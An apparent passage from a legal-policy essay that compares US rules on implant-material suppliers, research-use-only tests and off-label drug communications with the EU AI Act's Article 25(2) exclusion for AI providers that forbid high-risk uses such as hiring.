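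*Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, a House Judiciary Committee report on a bill to protect suppliers of implant materials, explains why a supplier might leave the market even if it kept winning in court. Citing a letter from DuPont, it states that patients had sued the company 651 times in 41 states over sales of less than $100 worth of Teflon. DuPont had spent several million dollars on its defence. Even a total of $5 million would be less than $8,000 a case, which is low for a product liability suit but far out of proportion to the sales.

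A supplier may therefore forbid a use even when its product is suitable for it. For most materials, the implant market was tiny. It used 0.002 per cent as much polyester yarn as other markets did, so a yarn maker would lose little by giving it up, even if the loss of supply hurt a company that needed the yarn for a good implant. An AI provider might ban hiring tools for the same reason if they brought in little money and many legal claims. The ban would then not be evidence of how well its model ranks applicants.

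The *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* became law that August. According to *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, a summary by the liability insurer Medmarc, a supplier of materials isn't liable for harm from an implant unless it also made or sold the implant, or its materials failed to meet the contract's requirements. The Act also lets suppliers get out of lawsuits quickly and cheaply. In the congressional committee's version, a court could bring a supplier back into a case after the trial if the supplier's negligence or intentional wrongdoing had caused the harm.

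Opponents on the committee objected that the bill would protect even a supplier that knew its material would injure people. They also doubted that there was a shortage. A 1997 register of medical devices still listed several manufacturers, and often many, for almost every implant said to be at risk. The majority relied on market studies in which suppliers named liability as a prominent reason to avoid medical customers. Those studies show why suppliers might leave the medical market, but not how many patients went without a device.

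The Act and Article 25(2) of the EU's AI Act both limit what a supplier owes, but they encourage opposite choices. Congress wanted suppliers to keep selling for a sensitive use, so it protected those that did, whereas the EU's exclusion protects a provider that forbids the use. Under both laws, a supplier can be protected without telling the customer about known dangers, although the American law holds suppliers to specifications they have published or given to the manufacturer.

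The failure of Vitek's implant also held back better products. Bielajew, Donahue and colleagues (2021) write in *Knee orthopedics as a template for the temporomandibular joint* that the FDA had cleared the implant despite evidence that similar hip implants fragmented. In 1993 the agency moved all artificial jaw joints into its strictest class. By 2021 it had approved only four, while surgeons could choose from hundreds of knee systems. Some of that caution surely protected patients, but it also left people who had severe jaw disease with few options.

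### Tests labelled "research use only"

DuPont chose to issue its disclaimers, but makers of laboratory tests have a stronger reason to disclaim medical uses, because a label can exempt them from most of the FDA's rules. The label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." It is meant for products still in early development and for tools that scientists use in research unrelated to patient care.

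A company that sells a test for diagnosing patients generally has to register with the FDA, follow its manufacturing standards and report harmful incidents. Many tests also need the agency's clearance or approval before sale. A properly labelled research product is exempt from most of these requirements. Malone's *A New Chapter in FDA Regulation* reports that many clinical laboratories nevertheless used such products in their own tests for patients, a practice the FDA had long condemned.

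The research-use-only restriction therefore failed to keep diagnostic products away from patients, and it reduced what anyone knew about them. FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013) warns that laboratories had, in some cases, diagnosed patients using products that had unproven performance and might not be manufactured consistently. The patients didn't know this. The agency feared serious harm to them but gave no count of injuries, and a wrong test result can be as hard to trace as a biased ranking.

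Under the guidance, a label alone doesn't qualify a product for the exemption. The FDA looks at all the circumstances of a sale to decide what use the maker intends. For example, if a company's sales staff regularly call on laboratories that do no research, the agency may conclude that it is selling tests for patients. Selling them without the required clearance or approval is then unlawful. Some makers ask customers to certify that they won't use a product on patients. The FDA considers these certificates, but they don't excuse a maker whose conduct contradicts them. Under the same approach, a box ticked by customers wouldn't excuse an AI company whose conduct contradicted it.

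A 2011 draft had gone further and seemed to make companies police their customers. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article*, the final version dropped that language and focused on steps that encourage clinical use. RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that critics had seen the policy as a dramatic expansion of the FDA's power because it judged companies by how customers actually used a product. A bill introduced that August would have limited the agency's power to stop sales to customers known to ignore the label.

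Under the 2013 guidance, if a maker helps a clinical laboratory check that its test works on patients, or provides information on how to interpret results clinically, the FDA counts that as evidence that the maker intends the test for patients. This should worry anyone who wants to copy the guidance for AI.

Suppose a hospital laboratory uses a research-only chemical to detect a gene that affects cancer treatment. The maker can repair the hospital's equipment and, for a genuine research tool, explain how long to leave samples in the chemical. But if its scientists help the laboratory measure how often the test misses the gene, the company may lose its exemption. The maker therefore has a reason to refuse, although its help would make patients safer.

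Under a similar rule, an AI provider couldn't forbid hiring tools in its terms while its sales staff courted recruitment firms, which would close the most obvious loophole in Article 25(2). But if one of its engineers helped a recruitment firm test for age bias, that help would also be evidence against the provider. A better rule would count marketing as evidence that the provider accepts a use, but not warnings or help with testing.

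### What drug companies may tell doctors

The FDA has tried to draw such a line for off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a use the agency hasn't approved. Doctors may generally do this when they judge it right for a patient. This may be most common when no approved treatment exists or the approved ones have failed. The restriction applies to the manufacturer, which may not sell the drug for the unapproved use.

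A drug manufacturer takes a legal risk when it discusses unapproved (off-label) uses, because anything it tells doctors about such a use may count as evidence that it intends the drug for that use and is therefore selling it unlawfully. A company that knows about a dangerous side effect in off-label patients thus has a reason to be careful about mentioning it, even though doctors will go on prescribing the drug.

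The FDA has loosened this restriction in stages since 2009, when it issued guidance on sending journal articles to doctors. In 2021 it clarified that a company doesn't intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors prescribe its product that way. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) adds that the agency won't treat certain scientific communications, "standing alone", as evidence of a new intended use.

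To qualify, a communication must be truthful and give doctors the information they need to judge the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence. It must include a published source, such as a journal article or a clinical guideline, based on scientifically sound studies. If flaws make a study unreliable, the company shouldn't send it, even with a full list of those flaws. The FDA sets extra conditions for summaries the company writes itself, because no independent publisher has judged them.

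Suppose doctors prescribe an arthritis drug for a rare skin disease, and a sound study finds that it helps a third of patients but damages the liver in one in fifty. The manufacturer could send doctors the article with the recommended disclosures. It couldn't expect the same protection for a brochure that mentioned only the patients who got better. The rule distinguishes informing doctors about a use from encouraging it, so it resembles an arrangement in which an AI provider forbids a use but still publishes its known failures.

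The words "standing alone" leave some risk. Sidley's *FDA's Latest Off-Label Guidance* (2023), a law firm's commentary on the draft, objected that a company could follow every recommendation and still face liability for off-label promotion. The final version keeps the phrase but states that knowledge of an off-label use and a compliant communication about it are not enough, even together. A cautious company may still worry about what other evidence an investigator could add.

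The guidance doesn't yet provide evidence on whether more information makes off-label prescribing safer. It isn't binding, and in March 2026 the FDA still listed it as not for current implementation, pending a budget office review of its paperwork requirements. It also permits manufacturers to share information about unapproved uses but doesn't require them to, although a separate duty requires them to keep a drug's official labelling accurate about what is known of its safety.

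There is also a serious argument for keeping some limits. A company that could freely promote every promising use would have less reason to run the trials that approval requires, and patients might take an ineffective drug when an effective one was available. An AI provider could similarly publish a short list of its model's failures in hiring instead of running proper tests. The FDA addresses this risk for drugs by protecting information only if it meets a standard of quality.

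Article 25(2) has no equivalent protection for warnings. A provider that forbids high-risk uses and then publishes its model's error rates in hiring might worry that it no longer "clearly" excludes those uses. Guidelines could remove that worry by stating that publishing such information doesn't, by itself, count as accepting the use. Adopting the FDA's position on knowledge would also help, since a provider would have less reason to avoid finding out what its customers build.

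### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When Congress protected suppliers of implant materials, it could cite the federal requirement that device makers show their products were safe and effective. Employers will have no such assurance about the hiring tool, because the seller will normally assess it itself. Outside review does not guarantee safety or effectiveness, as two FDA advisory committees had declared that long-term trials established both for Proplast. But the FDA could at least order the implant off the market everywhere. Research-only tests are more like the hiring tool, since laboratories used them on patients without FDA review.

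The off-label rules also depend on doctors, because the 2025 guidance covers communications with licensed professionals, who can weigh a study against what they know about a patient. A recruiter has no comparable training in judging a model's error rates, and the two founders of a start-up may not have it either. A provider that wanted to warn them would have to explain what to check as well as what had gone wrong. Even experts can misjudge a danger, as Homsy did with Teflon, although he came to DuPont straight from doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and knew the research well.

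Materials also stay the same after delivery. Charnley's 1963 findings about Teflon were still valid in 1983. But a provider that runs its model over the internet can change it overnight, which may make its warnings and the hiring firm's tests out of date. The firm would need a new warning whenever an update affected its product, so one letter and a signed disclaimer would be even less adequate for such a model than they were for Teflon.

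But remote control also lets an AI provider fix a fault in every product at once or cut off a dangerous one the same day. DuPont could stop shipping Teflon, but the implants already in patients stayed there until surgeons removed them, in Jacobs's case in 1992. The Eighth Circuit excused DuPont partly because it had no control over how Vitek designed, tested or made the implants. That reasoning fits a downloaded model such as Whisper better than one the provider runs each time a recruiter uploads an application.
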